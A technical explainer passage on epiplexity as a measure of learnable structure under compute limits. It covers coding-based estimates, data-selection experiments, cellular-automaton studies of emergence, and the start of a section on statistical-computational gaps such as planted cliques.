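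Suppose we fix the key before measuring the epiplexity of the data. $X$ then has only one possible value. A program that contains the key can recompute the file quickly and give it probability 1, so nothing remains unexplained. The program consists of the 128-bit key and perhaps a few thousand bits of code, which is a much shorter description than the 128 million bits needed to treat the file as coin flips.

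If the key is instead drawn at random as part of $X$, the file is the output of a pseudorandom generator with the key as its seed. By the theorem on pseudorandom output, the file is then almost all noise. The table compares the two cases, using fast predictors as the family $V$ and non-uniform tests for HILL entropy.

| Measure | Key fixed in advance | Key drawn with the data |
|---|---|---|
| Shannon entropy | 0 bits | 128 bits |
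| Time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity | About 128 bits plus the code | About 128 bits plus the code |
| Sophistication | At most the length of the code | At most the length of the code |
| HILL entropy | About 0 bits | About 128 million bits |
| V-entropy | 0 bits | About 128 million bits |
| Time-bounded entropy | About 0 bits | About 128 million bits |
| Epiplexity | About 128 bits plus the code | A small constant |

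The division between structure and noise in the first column is slightly imprecise. A model could store only 108 bits of the key and average over the roughly one million ways to complete it. That would move 20 bits from epiplexity to time-bounded entropy and leave the total almost unchanged.

No feasible learner could find the model that contains the key from the file alone. At a billion billion keys per second, trying them all would take about ten trillion years. A cleverer method wouldn't help either, because if it could use early outputs to predict later ones noticeably better than chance for typical keys, it could efficiently distinguish the function from a random one, which the assumption rules out. To the learner, the file is therefore 128 million bits of noise in both cases.

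The fixed-key case applies to most datasets. When $X$ is a set of samples from one distribution, everything about that distribution is fixed before the observer chooses a model. Any regularity in it that a short, fast program can express may count as structure, even if nobody could find it from the samples. The proof that epiplexity can grow relies on this, because the compact model it uses contains a key that an efficient learner couldn't recover.

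### What epiplexity adds to earlier measures

In the table, time-bounded entropy behaves much like HILL entropy and V-entropy. The main addition is a separate figure for the length of the model. V-entropy is zero for the fixed-key file and would also be zero for a file of a million zeros, so it doesn't reflect that only the first file's predictor needs a key.

Sophistication also separates a model from the noise, but it lets the model run for any length of time. Elmoznino, Kasetty and colleagues (2026) still prefer that version in *Defining and Generating Compositional Structure*, where they use it to measure the structure that appears only when parts are combined. They count the bits needed to describe the best model of the whole, with no limit on running time, to someone who already has the best models of the parts. For instance, if the same block of code occurs once in each of two program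 fragments, turning it into a reusable function saves space only after the fragments are joined. An ideal model with unlimited time would find such a block even if both fragments were encrypted with short keys, but an observer that had to fix its model before the keys were drawn would see noise.

Unlike sophistication, which describes a single string, epiplexity describes a random variable, so anyone using it must decide what to treat as random and what to treat as fixed. For the file of pseudorandom outputs, that decision changes the amount of noise from almost none to 128 million bits.

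### Counting the cost of training

Finzi and colleagues criticise V-entropy for limiting the time needed to run a predictor but not the time needed to find it. They say their approach puts a single limit on both. In their formal definition, however, $T$ limits only the time a model takes to return probabilities and samples.

Training counts towards the limit if the program $P$ is itself a training run, which starts from an untrained network, trains it and then applies it to the data. Their practical estimates take this form. For a network with $N$ parameters, $D$ training tokens and a dataset of $\mathcal{D}$ tokens, they require

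$$6ND + 2N\mathcal{D} \le T,$$

where the first term is the computation for training and the second is for evaluating the data. A network trained on the fixed-key file would never do noticeably better than coin flips, so this estimate would find almost no structure where the definition finds a key. Nothing in the definition forces a program to do its own training, though. It may simply store a key or a set of finished weights, for which it pays in length but not in time.

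Even the estimates don't count all the computation used in the search. *Requential Coding* (2026) describes the more rigorous of the two estimation methods, in which a sender encodes a student network using synthetic data from a series of teacher networks. The receiver replays only the student's training, and the time limit applies to this replay. The limit does not cover the computation the sender uses to train the teachers and try out different settings.

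Finzi and colleagues mention one repair in a footnote, which is to admit only the models that a given training procedure can reach with a given network architecture. This would exclude the model with the key, but the result would depend on the choice of procedure. Two later variants instead extend the budget to other resources. In *Financial Epiplexity*, Noguer i Alonso (2026) gives a market investor separate limits for training, evaluation, memory, search and other resources, on the grounds that a short program behind a price series may be practically impossible to discover before the market changes. In *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, Takahashi and Hayashi (2026) let the budget cover running time, memory or training. Under either approach, a strict enough limit on training or search would make the fixed-key file count as noise.

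Leaving out the computation needed for the search matters, because the assumption behind the theorems also makes searching hard. *Hardness Conjectures as Information Constraints* (2026) describes Yanyi Liu and Rafael Pass's theorem that one-way functions exist if and only if computing time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity is mildly hard on average. "Mildly hard" means that for some polynomial $p$, every efficient randomised algorithm gets the answer wrong with probability at least $1/p(n)$ on random $n$-bit strings, once $n$ is large enough. *On One-way Functions and the Worst-case Hardness of Time-Bounded Kolmogorov Complexity* (Liu and Pass, 2023) extended this work from average-case to worst-case hardness.

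## How is learnable structure measured in practice, and what does it predict?

Epiplexity is the length of the best model that runs within a time limit, but nobody can search through all programs. Finzi and colleagues therefore search only among neural networks, and they need a way to express a trained network's length in bits. Counting the stored weights would overstate how much the network has learned, since a network with a billion weights has just as many after training on only ten examples. A description of the training run also specifies the network, because repeating the run exactly produces the same weights, and it can take far fewer bits.

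### Prequential coding

Prequential coding, which the statistician Philip Dawid proposed in 1984, turns a training run into a code. A sender and a receiver start with identical untrained networks and agree on a training procedure. For each item of data $Z_i$ they do the following:

1. The sender encodes the item with the current network $P_i$, which takes $\log_2 1/P_i(Z_i)$ bits. The receiver has the same network and can decode the item.
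2. Both sides train on the item and arrive at the same new network, $P_{i+1}$.

After $M$ items the receiver has all the data and also the trained network $P_M$. The bits sent add up to the area under the training loss curve. To separate the network from the data, Finzi and colleagues subtract the bits that the trained network would need for the same items:

$$|P_M| \approx \sum_{i=0}^{M-1} \left(\log_2 \frac{1}{P_i(Z_i)} - \log_2 \frac{1}{P_M(Z_i)}\right).$$

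On a graph, this is the area under the loss curve and above the final loss. The table shows the calculation for three invented files of five bytes each.

| File | Bits for each item | Total | Bits with the trained network | Estimated model length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learnable text | 8, 7, 6, 5, 4 | 30 | 5 × 3.5 = 17.5 | 12.5 |
| Random bytes | 8, 8, 8, 8, 8 | 40 | 5 × 8 = 40 | 0 |
| One byte repeated | 8, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 9 | 0 | 9 |

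For the text, the five differences are 4.5, 3.5, 2.5, 1.5 and 0.5 bits. With longer files, the estimate would stay at 9 bits for the repeated byte but would keep growing for the text as long as the loss kept falling.

Because one training run gives only one candidate model, Finzi and colleagues train networks of many sizes for different amounts of time. For each network, they add its estimated length in bits to the number of bits it needs for the test data. They keep the network with the smallest sum among those within the compute limit.

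### Why the area is only a heuristic

The subtraction assumes symmetry of information, under which the description length of the network equals that of the network and data together minus that of the data given the network. Real codes give only upper bounds on both lengths, and the difference between two upper bounds can be too high or too low. For example, if the shortest descriptions take 25 and 15 bits, the network accounts for 10 bits, but codes that take 30 and 28 bits give an estimate of 2. Symmetry of information also does not hold in general under time limits, so even if a program of the estimated length exists, it may run for too long.

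Researchers had used similar sums before, partly to judge representations, the features a network computes from its input. Elena Voita and Ivan Titov proposed description-length probing in 2020. In this method, a small classifier learns to predict a label from a representation, and the score is the number of bits needed to send the labels. The prequential version does not subtract anything from the sum, so a run like the one for the text above would score 30 bits.

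William Whitney and colleagues' surplus description length, also from 2020, subtracts either the entropy of the data or a fixed target loss. If the text had a true entropy of 3 bits per item, its surplus would be 15 bits, the total number of extra bits due to imperfect prediction. Xiao Zhang and colleagues' information transfer, from the same year, sums a difference between losses on held-out test data to measure how much a classifier has learned. Whitney and colleagues look for representations with a small surplus because these make a task easy to learn, whereas Finzi and colleagues look for data with high epiplexity because it gives the learner more to learn.

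### Requential coding

Much of a prequential code goes on specifying exactly which items the network saw, although another typical sample from the same source would have trained it about as well. Requential coding avoids this cost. It encodes a student network that trains on samples from a teacher, which is usually a copy of the same network that trains on the real data. Each step works as follows:

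1. The student generates a numbered list of candidate batches. A shared random seed lets the receiver generate the same list.
2. The sender chooses a batch from the list, using a rule that makes the choice equivalent to a random sample from the teacher, and transmits its number.
3. Both sides train the student on that batch. The receiver never needs the teacher.

The number takes roughly as many bits as the divergence between the teacher $Q_t$ and the student $P_t$,

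$$\mathrm{KL}(Q_t \| P_t) = E_{X \sim Q_t}\left[\log_2 \frac{Q_t(X)}{P_t(X)}\right].$$

Suppose the teacher gives one of two outcomes a probability of 0.9. If the student gives it 0.5, the divergence is 0.53 bits. At 0.8 it is 0.05 bits, and it is zero once the student matches the teacher. Even then, a prequential code would still need about 0.47 bits per outcome on average, because the outcome remains unpredictable.

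*Requential Coding* proves that the expected message at each step is at most $\mathrm{KL} + 2\log_2(1+\mathrm{KL}) + 5.21$ bits. Training batches contain more than 100,000 tokens, so the last two terms add little and the model length is close to the summed divergence. For a network with 100 million parameters, the paper estimates with 99 per cent confidence that chance variation changes the total by less than 1 per cent. Decoding takes about as much computation as ordinary training. Unlike the area under the curve, this is a real code for a network that runs within the budget, although the network it encodes is the student rather than the teacher.

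Sending the code would usually be impractical, because the sender would need about $2^{\mathrm{KL}}$ candidates per batch. Researchers instead measure the code's length by sampling directly from the teacher and adding up the divergences. Finzi and colleagues found that this is typically 2 to 10 times slower than the prequential estimate, depending on the batch size, the sequence length and how efficiently the teacher generates samples. *Requential Coding* puts the number of arithmetic operations at 2.33 times that of ordinary training.

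The two methods are related. If one fixed teacher already matches the data and the student ends up matching the teacher, the summed divergence is approximately the area under the student's loss curve above its final loss. A fixed teacher predicts much better than the student at first, which makes the code long. If the teacher improves along with the student, their predictions stay closer and the code is shorter, which helps explain why prequential estimates are typically several times larger.

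### Text, chess and images

Finzi and colleagues used requential coding to compare 5 billion tokens each of web text (OpenWebText), chess games (Lichess) and small greyscale images (CIFAR-5M). A token was one character for the text and chess, and one pixel for the images. The networks had up to 160 million parameters, and the compute limit was $6 \times 10^{18}$ operations.

Web text had the most epiplexity, followed by chess and then the images. The images had the most total information, but more than 99 per cent of it was noise, such as the exact brightness of individual pixels. Structure was a tiny fraction of the total in all three datasets. In a later comparison that also used 5 billion tokens per dataset, *Requential Coding* again found more structure in text than in images, and little in random or repeating strings.

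To reach larger scales, Finzi and colleagues used published scaling laws, which predict the loss of a network with $N$ parameters after training on $D$ tokens:

$$L = (D_0/D)^{\beta} + (N_0/N)^{\alpha} + L_{\min}.$$

Here $L_{\min}$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited data and an unlimited network, and all the constants depend on the type of data. Applying the prequential estimate to this curve gives the epiplexity of a dataset of $\mathcal{D}$ tokens, which approaches a limit as compute grows:

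$$S_\infty = \frac{\beta}{1-\beta} D_0^{\beta}\, \mathcal{D}^{1-\beta}.$$

For a trillion tokens and $10^{25}$ operations, roughly the compute used to train the language model Llama 3 70B, language again had the most epiplexity and images the least. Video had less than images of the same resolution, probably because successive frames repeat so much. With the constants that Finzi and colleagues list, the limiting formula gives about 90 billion bits for language, 5 billion for 32 × 32 images coded as raw pixels, and 14 billion for images coded as a 32 × 32 grid of symbols from a learned vocabulary. Part of the difference between types of data therefore comes from how the data is divided into tokens.

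These large-scale figures are less reliable than the measurements at $6 \times 10^{18}$ operations. They rely on the heuristic area and on the assumption that one power law describes all of training, though nobody measured the loss at these sizes for this purpose.

### How much the estimate depends on the learner

Finzi and colleagues list several sources of error, including the restriction to one architecture and one training algorithm, imperfect settings such as the learning rate, and the limited number of network sizes they could try. They believe these errors are mostly too small to change the ranking of datasets whose estimates differ clearly. The two estimation methods ranked similar datasets in much the same way, but Finzi and colleagues warn that this may not hold in general.

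The number of bits is much less stable than the ranking. *Requential Coding* averaged the teacher's recent weights, and periodically reset the teacher to the student and retrained it to its previous loss. Both changes shortened the code without making the student worse. Larger networks also needed fewer bits to reach a given loss, even with a hundred times as many parameters. The measured length is an upper bound that falls as researchers find better networks and teachers. It also includes everything the student learned and later forgot, because the code can only grow during training.

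Poor tuning can inflate the prequential estimate of structure. Suppose a slower learner codes the same five items of text in 8, 7.5, 7, 6 and 5 bits and ends at the same loss of 3.5. Its estimated length is 16 bits instead of 12.5. The full procedure would reject this learner because its total description is longer. But an estimate from a single training run doesn't compare total description lengths across learners, and several of the studies that link epiplexity to performance use such estimates.

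### New data from the same source

A theorem bounds a network's expected loss on new data of the same kind by its training loss plus a penalty that grows with the network's code length per training token, so at equal training loss, the bound is lower for a network with a shorter code. *Requential Coding* applied this to character-level web text with 2 billion training tokens. As the networks grew from 1.7 million to 247 million parameters, the bound fell from 1.51 to 1.38 nats per character. When the researchers instead trained a network repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, the bound was lowest after about one pass and then rose, correctly predicting that the network would gradually overfit.

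For unfamiliar tasks, Finzi and colleagues suggest choosing data that makes the model longer, because a learner that has to acquire more structure may acquire more parts that it can reuse elsewhere. No theorem supports this suggestion. It is compatible with the earlier recommendation, which concerns how to choose a model once the data is given.

### Chess games in two orders

Finzi and colleagues tested the idea by training networks on the same chess games in two formats, one with the moves followed by the final board position and the other with the board first. A network can work out the board from the moves by following the rules, but to recover the moves from the board, it must infer how the game unfolded. The board-first format had higher epiplexity and higher time-bounded entropy, except at small compute budgets, where the two formats had similar values.

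The researchers then trained 10-million-parameter networks on 50,000 examples of each of two new tasks. The networks did about equally well at solving difficult chess puzzles, but the one that had learned from board-first games was clearly better at judging which side was ahead.

This comparison is fairly clean because the games were identical. However, the evaluation task required the network to produce what followed a given board, as in board-first training. Networks trained on the other format had learned to write boards at the end of a game and had no practice starting from one. Board-first training gave no such advantage on the puzzles, which used sequences of moves. Familiarity with the format could therefore explain the result just as well as the amount of structure.

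### Choosing training data

Finzi and colleagues also re-examined an experiment by Yiding Jiang and colleagues, who trained 1.3-billion-parameter language models on 125 billion tokens of the Pile, a large text collection. Their method, Adaptive Data Optimization (ADO), samples more from the parts of a collection on which the loss is falling fastest. Compared with ordinary sampling, ADO improved results on seven tasks and predictions on two other text collections. Finzi and colleagues found that it also raised the prequential estimate of epiplexity. But because ADO samples more from data on which the loss is falling, it will tend to increase the area under the loss curve and above the final loss, whether or not the larger area explains the better results.

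Su, Potapczynski and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test in *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. They trained a separate 124-million-parameter model on each of the five largest parts of the Pile, then compared each part's estimated epiplexity with its model's average accuracy on seven tasks. The correlation was 0.88, with a p-value of 0.05. The overall size of a model's weights had a correlation of only 0.01 with average accuracy.

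The comparison has only five data points, and the parts differ in many ways besides epiplexity. A collection of web pages scored highest on both measures, while scientific papers from arXiv and code from GitHub scored lowest. The tasks were mostly questions about everyday reasoning, school science and ordinary prose, so web pages may simply be the most relevant training material.

Su and colleagues then built EpiSelect, which uses epiplexity to choose the data during training. It repeatedly fits a curve to the loss on each part of the collection and predicts how much one more token would increase the area above the current loss. If the loss drops slightly, the area grows by that drop multiplied by all the tokens seen so far. When the parts don't affect one another, the predicted gain per token is

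$$-n\frac{dL}{dn} = \alpha\,(L - \varepsilon),$$

where $n$ is the number of tokens seen from that part, $\varepsilon$ is the lowest loss the curve can reach and $\alpha$ sets how fast the loss approaches it. With $\alpha = 0.3$, a part whose loss is 1 nat above its floor offers a gain of 0.3 nats, and a part only 0.1 nats above its floor offers 0.03. EpiSelect would sample the former about 1.3 times as often, before some further smoothing. The full version also estimates how training on one part helps with the others.

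The models were trained on about 15 billion tokens from the Common Pile, a newer collection with 30 sources. The table shows their average percentage accuracy on ten tasks, with the standard deviation over three runs.

| Model | No selection | ADO | EpiSelect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million parameters | 38.7 ± 0.5 | 39.4 ± 0.2 | 39.5 ± 0.3 |
| 1.3 billion parameters | 42.2 ± 0.2 | 42.8 ± 0.2 | 43.3 ± 0.1 |

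EpiSelect performs as well as ADO for the smaller model. For the larger one, it scores 1.1 points higher than no selection and 0.5 points higher than ADO, a small difference but larger than the variation between runs.

Because Su and colleagues changed the data themselves, this is evidence that their selection rule causes better results. It is weaker evidence that epiplexity does, because the rule also changes the mixture of subjects and styles, which could help too. Showing that structure is the cause would take datasets that match in subject, style and format but differ in epiplexity. The rule also maximises a stand-in for epiplexity, and they leave open whether this maximises epiplexity itself.

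They found that, on the Pile, a model trained only on the web-page portion did better than one trained with ADO, and that the amount of web text each selection method chose largely predicted its results, so they switched to the Common Pile. The amount of web text may also explain some of ADO's earlier success on the Pile.

### Generating data and training on a substitute score

Su and colleagues also used epiplexity to train a generator of synthetic text. They used one copy of the language model GPT-2 as the generator and another as the learner, and rewarded the generator when training the learner on the generator's latest text reduced the learner's loss on stored past samples. This reward kept the text fairly natural. The text became highly repetitive when they instead rewarded the generator for text the learner could easily predict, and drifted towards noise when they rewarded only progress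 on the current batch.

With the epiplexity reward, the learner's average score on seven language tasks rose from 73.9 to 76.7. But a learner trained on text from an unmodified GPT-2 reached 76.0, and the two other rewards gave 75.9 and 76.3. Su and colleagues acknowledge that the gain isn't specific to the epiplexity reward and that the differences between methods are small compared with the variation between runs. Training on any of the synthetic text also made the learner slightly worse at predicting real text.

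Vivekananda and colleagues tested an easier-to-compute substitute for epiplexity on images. A trainable encoder network turned each image into 192 numbers, and a simple predictor estimated those numbers from fixed random features of the image. The score rewarded the encoder when the predictor needed many independent directions. After ten passes through ImageNet, a linear classifier using the encoder's output identified 3.19 per cent of images correctly. When the predictor received partly masked views instead of whole images, accuracy rose to 7.02 per cent with the same score.

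Training the encoder with a different score, which rewarded numbers that the predictor could explain, made its output far more predictable. The predictor removed 83.5 per cent of the error on held-out images, compared with 18.6 per cent for the encoder trained on masked views with the original score. Yet classification accuracy was only 3.30 per cent. These results are for the substitute score, not epiplexity, and the accuracies are all low, but they show that an encoder's output can become much easier to predict without becoming more useful for recognising what is in an image.

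## Why can a simple rule look complicated to a limited learner?

A short program can produce data that only a much longer model can predict quickly. An observer with enough time can predict the data by running the program, but one with less time has to rely on regularities in the output, which may take far more bits to record than the program itself. Finzi and colleagues looked for this effect in small cellular automata, in random sequences with part of the source hidden, and in chess games.

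### Three rules on the same grid

Most of the experiments use elementary cellular automata. Each automaton is a row of cells that are either 0 or 1, and a cell's next state depends only on the current states of the cell and its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible patterns, and a rule assigns a next state to each pattern, so there are $2^8 = 256$ rules, numbered 0 to 255.

Finzi and colleagues compared rules 15, 30 and 54 on a ring of 64 cells. They trained transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, to read a starting row and predict the row 48 steps later. To avoid start-up effects, they took each starting row from a run that had already lasted 1,000 steps. The estimates are for 100 million cells of output.

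| Rule | A cell's next state | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | The opposite of its left neighbour | Low | Low |
| 30 | Its left neighbour's state, reversed if the cell itself or its right neighbour is 1 | As high as possible | About zero |
| 54 | Its own state, reversed if either neighbour is 1 | Medium | High |

Under rule 15, the 48 reversals cancel out, so each cell ends up with the starting state of the cell 48 places to its left. The networks learned this almost immediately, but they made no progress on rule 30. On rule 54, where small patterns travel through a repeating background and collide, their predictions kept improving slowly with more compute. The programs for the three rules are about equally short and do the same amount of computation.

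Rule 30's output is noise for these networks, but not for every observer with the same time limit. A direct simulation takes 64 × 48 = 3,072 cell updates, while even the smallest network in the experiment needs several hundred thousand operations to predict one row, by the usual estimate of two operations per weight per cell. A short simulator would therefore fit within every time limit tested, so by the formal definition all three rules would have very little structure and no noise. The experiment measures how much a transformer learns in training when it must predict the final row without computing the rows in between.

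The design of a network can matter more than its size. In *Why Do Conventional World Models Fail to Learn Cellular Automata?* (2026), networks had to infer unknown rules from examples. On automata that were not in the training data, a two-layer transformer scored 25.8 out of 100, a four-layer one 85.6, and a much larger eight-layer one 52.7. Giving the two-layer network each cell's 3 × 3 neighbourhood in the latest frame as an extra input raised its score to 99.9.

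### Running a rule backwards

Predicting a one-way permutation's output from its input takes far less computation than predicting the input from the output. To look for the same asymmetry in trained networks, Finzi and colleagues ran rule 30 for eight steps on rows of increasing length. The transformers matched an unlimited observer when predicting forwards, so eight steps of rule 30 are learnable, even though 48 steps looked like pure noise. They stayed measurably worse than an unlimited observer when predicting backwards.

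Finzi and colleagues call rule 30 a conjectured one-way function, but it is easy to undo. If $x$ is the old row and $y$ the new one, the rule is

$$y_i = x_{i-1} \oplus (x_i \vee x_{i+1}),$$

where $\vee$ means "or". Someone who knows $y$ and two neighbouring cells of $x$ can solve for the cell to their left, then for the next one, and so on around the ring. Trying all four possibilities for the two cells finds every row that could have come before. Spencer (2013), in *Cellular Automata in Cryptographic Random Generators*, gives an inversion algorithm for rules of this kind. Eight steps back there are at most $4^8$ = 65,536 chains of earlier rows to follow, so for a fixed number of steps the work grows only in proportion to the length of the row. *Insights Gained after a Decade of Cellular Automata-based Cryptography* (2024) describes two attacks on a random-number generator based on rule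 30, both of which exploit the rule's simple algebra. The theorem about one-way permutations therefore doesn't explain the backward gap, which is evidence about what transformers learn.

The earlier comparison of chess formats shows a similar asymmetry, though again there is no proof that the two directions differ in difficulty. Board-first games were harder to predict but had more structure by the measure used, and networks trained on them later judged positions better.

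Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2024), in *Intelligence at the Edge of Chaos*, had already found that language models trained on complex cellular automaton rules did better at reasoning tasks and at predicting chess moves than models trained on uniform or periodic rules. The models trained on complex rules often also did better than those trained on highly chaotic ones. This fits the high epiplexity of rule 54, but Zhang and colleagues did not measure epiplexity.

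### Hidden inputs

The writer of a detective story can choose the culprit first and then plant the clues. A reader who wants to predict the culprit's name has to reason back from the clues, which the writer never had to do. Finzi and colleagues take this example from the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever and build two experiments on the same principle.

In one, a random row of 32 cells goes through four steps of rule 30, and the network sees the starting row with its first $h$ cells missing. The generating program only has to run the rule and delete $h$ cells. A predictor needs the probability of a final row $y$ given the visible cells $v$, which is

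$$P(y \mid v) = \frac{\#\{u : f(u,v) = y\}}{2^h}.$$

Here $u$ runs over the $2^h$ ways to fill the gap, and $f$ applies the four steps. If only one filling produces $y$, encoding the final row takes $h$ bits. With $h = 5$, a predictor could keep a list of 32 candidates and cross out candidates as each new cell of the final row rules them out.

For values of $h$ from 0 to 5, the networks' loss converged to $h$ bits. The compute needed to reach that loss grew exponentially with $h$, and the measured epiplexity also rose. This would be expected if the networks were searching through all the candidates, but Finzi and colleagues infer the search from the loss curves and did not check the networks' internal workings. The extra structure appears only while $h$ is small enough for a network to carry out the search. For larger $h$, the missing cells just make the output look more random.

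The other experiment allows a strategy that takes less computation. It uses Markov chains, random sequences in which the probabilities for the next symbol depend only on the current one. With eight symbols, a table of eight rows specifies these probabilities. The researchers drew a new random table for each sequence, hid $h$ of its rows, and showed the network the remaining rows followed by 512 symbols from the chain. The network can look up the probabilities if the current symbol's row is visible, but otherwise it has to estimate them by counting what has followed that symbol so far.

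A three-layer transformer reached the lowest loss possible using both methods, and it learned to look up rows before it learned to count. Epiplexity was higher with one to seven hidden rows than with none or all eight, where a single method is enough. The networks learned an efficient method, counting, that the generating program doesn't contain, and their final losses match the theoretical values for that method. This makes the result better evidence than the rule 30 version that predicting can take more machinery than generating.

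*Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (2026) hides the outcomes of some cell patterns throughout training, and finds that transformers can infer these outcomes from their effects on later rows. In *Spatial Induction Heads* (2026), two-layer transformers read the start of a run and must continue it under a rule that was not in their training data.

Any model that has to assign probabilities to data must also work backwards, whether or not it predicts one symbol at a time. Variational autoencoders, for example, train a separate network to infer hidden causes, although they don't need that network to generate samples. Both experiments give some support to Finzi and colleagues' unproved suspicion that there is no general limit to how much structure computation can create.

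### Emergence as a gap between two observers

Scientists speak of emergence when a system's large-scale behaviour shows patterns that are hard to foresee from the rules for its parts. Finzi and colleagues define it by comparing two observers, one with a time limit $T_1$ and one with a limit $T_2$ that grows faster as the system gets larger. Let $\Phi$ be one step of a rule on $n$ cells and $\Phi^k$ be $k$ steps, where $k$ may depend on $n$. A rule with random starting states $X$ is epiplexity-emergent if some choice of $T_1$, $T_2$ and $k$ gives

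$$S_{T_1}(\Phi(X) \mid X) - S_{T_2}(\Phi(X) \mid X) = \Theta(1),$$

$$S_{T_1}(\Phi^k(X) \mid X) - S_{T_2}(\Phi^k(X) \mid X) = \omega(1).$$

Both observers also know $n$ and $k$. $\Theta(1)$ means the difference stays within constant bounds as $n$ grows, and $\omega(1)$ means it grows without limit. The observers thus need models of about the same length to predict one step, but as $n$ grows, the observer with less time needs an ever longer model to predict many steps.

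Conway's Game of Life, the motivating example, runs on a two-dimensional grid. A live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. One pattern of five live cells, the glider, moves one cell diagonally every four steps. On a board of 1,000 by 1,000 cells, simulating 400 steps takes 400 million cell updates. An observer that recognises a lone glider can skip this simulation and predict that it will move 100 cells diagonally.

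To use such shortcuts, the observer has to store what gliders and other objects look like, how they move and what happens when they collide. Larger boards have room for more kinds of objects and collisions, so the observer's best model should keep growing, while the simulator's stays the same length. If the observer with less time sees only noise, as the transformers did after 48 steps of rule 30, its model stays short and the rule does not count as emergent.

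Finzi and colleagues have not proved that the Game of Life meets the definition, and they give no other proven example. They expect a proof to be difficult because small changes to the rule can destroy the emergent behaviour.

In other accounts, emergence requires a shorter description, not a longer one. According to *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025), any claim of emergence requires a coarse-graining (a description that leaves out detail) that compresses the system and still predicts it. The two views are compatible because they compare different things. In the Game of Life, a list of gliders is shorter than a list of cells, but the laws of glider motion are longer than the game's rule. *Emergence* (2025), a review of the idea across the sciences, describes a related condition called informational closure, under which small-scale details don't improve large-scale predictions. Fluid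 dynamics meets this condition because we can predict a flow without tracking molecules.

Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining*, define emergence without reference to computation. They count a coarse-graining as emergent if it is admissible, does more than rename things, and improves some chosen attribute. For instance, they merge the 450 nodes of a network into 9 communities and check whether its efficiency, edge density and clustering increase. All three increase in one network but decrease in another of the same size. Under this definition, two observers with unlimited computation can still disagree about emergence if they choose different coarse-grainings or attributes. Finzi and colleagues' definition doesn't depend on such choices, but it covers only the disagreements that come from computing time.

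### The switch to brute force

To look for emergence in practice, Finzi and colleagues trained transformers to predict the row that rule 54 produces after 64 steps. Some networks predicted this final row directly. Others, which they call looped, first wrote out intermediate rows at regular intervals, much as a language model can write out its reasoning before it answers. The estimates count these extra rows toward the looped networks' compute and description length.

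With small compute budgets, direct prediction gave the shortest total description, and epiplexity rose as the budget grew. Beyond a certain budget, the networks that worked in 16 stages suddenly did better, and both the total description length and the epiplexity dropped sharply. Working in two, four or eight stages never helped. With 16 stages, each stage covers four steps, so a cell depends on only nine cells in the previous stage's row. With eight stages it depends on 17, and in direct prediction it can depend on the whole ring.

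Finzi and colleagues suggest that as compute increased, the direct networks learned more about moving patterns and their collisions, until the looped networks had enough compute to learn the rule itself and apply it repeatedly. This fits the curves, but they did not examine the networks to confirm it. A hand-written simulator would need only 4,096 cell updates per example, so the threshold reflects the compute needed for training to find the brute-force method, which is more than a computer needs to run it. The experiment also uses only one number of steps and, apparently, one row length, whereas the formal definition concerns what happens as rows get longer.

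As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published a replication of the threshold. The closest work is *LSTM-UT and Bounded Gated Memory for Looped Transformers* (2026), which trains networks to apply one shared block for each step of rule 30 on 64 cells. It tests whether they stay accurate for more steps than they saw in training, so it studies the brute-force method but not the switch to it.

Some theory supports the idea that simulation can be hard to avoid. *Do Language Models Need Sleep?* (2026) notes that predicting rule 110, another elementary automaton, is P-complete. A general method for predicting it much faster on parallel hardware would therefore speed up every polynomial-time computation in the same way, and no such method is known. A transformer with few layers can do little computation that must happen in sequence. But the P-completeness result concerns the general problem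 for a different rule, and it doesn't establish how much structure a faster approximate model would need.

### More computation can mean more structure or less

More compute usually reveals more structure. Finzi and colleagues prove that the best network size and amount of training data both increase with the compute budget if returns diminish smoothly and larger networks learn more from each example. They expect epiplexity to increase as a result. A sudden improvement like the one for rule 54 breaks these assumptions.

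Chess strategy may be another case where enough computation would make the structure disappear. The rules fit into a few hundred bytes, and a short program could play perfectly by searching every possible continuation. But its running time grows exponentially with the size of the board, so nobody could play a real game this way. AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, instead uses a network with tens of millions of parameters. Finzi and colleagues did not measure epiplexity for chess, and a count of parameters overstates what a network has learned.

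A limited learner can also find structure in a system whose exact state it can no longer track. The Lorenz equations, a simplified model of convection, are chaotic, so tiny errors grow exponentially. Finzi and colleagues had a language model predict the state so far ahead that an initial error would grow by a factor of about ten trillion. The model did almost equally well with and without the starting state, and its estimated epiplexity was nearly the same. It had learned roughly how often the system visits each region of its butterfly-shaped attractor. An observer with enough computation and precision could follow the exact path and would not need to store the attractor's shape, because the shape follows from the equations.

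Two learners with different amounts of compute can have different concepts for the same data. If Finzi and colleagues are right about rule 54, a learner just below the compute threshold models moving patterns and their collisions, while a learner just above it models only the rule for a single cell. Giving the first learner more compute could make it drop concepts that had worked well.

They expect this kind of reversal to be rare with natural data. In principle, a simulation of basic physics could replace much of what a learner knows about animals or language, but it would need more computation than any learner could realistically have. Within realistic limits, they expect more computation to add structure.

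## How much structure is present in data but too costly to find?

A file of outputs from a pseudorandom function with a fixed key has a short, fast model that no feasible learner could find. Cryptographers design such data on purpose, but statisticians meet the same difficulty in much simpler problems, where they hide a simple pattern in random data and ask how much data a learner needs to find it. For many patterns, a learner with unlimited time needs only a small amount, while every known efficient algorithm needs far more. The range between the two amounts is called a statistical-computational gap. A dataset whose size falls in this range contains enough information to determine the pattern, but nobody knows how to extract it in a reasonable time.

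### A clique in a random graph

Suppose we toss a fair coin for each pair among $n$ people to decide whether they know each other, then choose $k$ of the people at random and introduce them all to one another. These $k$ people form a planted clique. The learner sees only who knows whom, and has to find the clique or at least tell whether there is one.

The largest clique that arises by chance has about $2\log_2 n$ members, or roughly 40 among a million people. A planted clique somewhat larger than this would be the largest in the graph, so an exhaustive search would find it, but the search would have to check about $10^{192}$ groups of 40. Kunisky and Mao (2026) review faster methods in *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted $\Theta(\sqrt{n})$-cliques*. These methods all need the planted clique to have at least a constant multiple of $\sqrt{n}$ members,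 and $\sqrt{n}$ is 1,000 for a million people.

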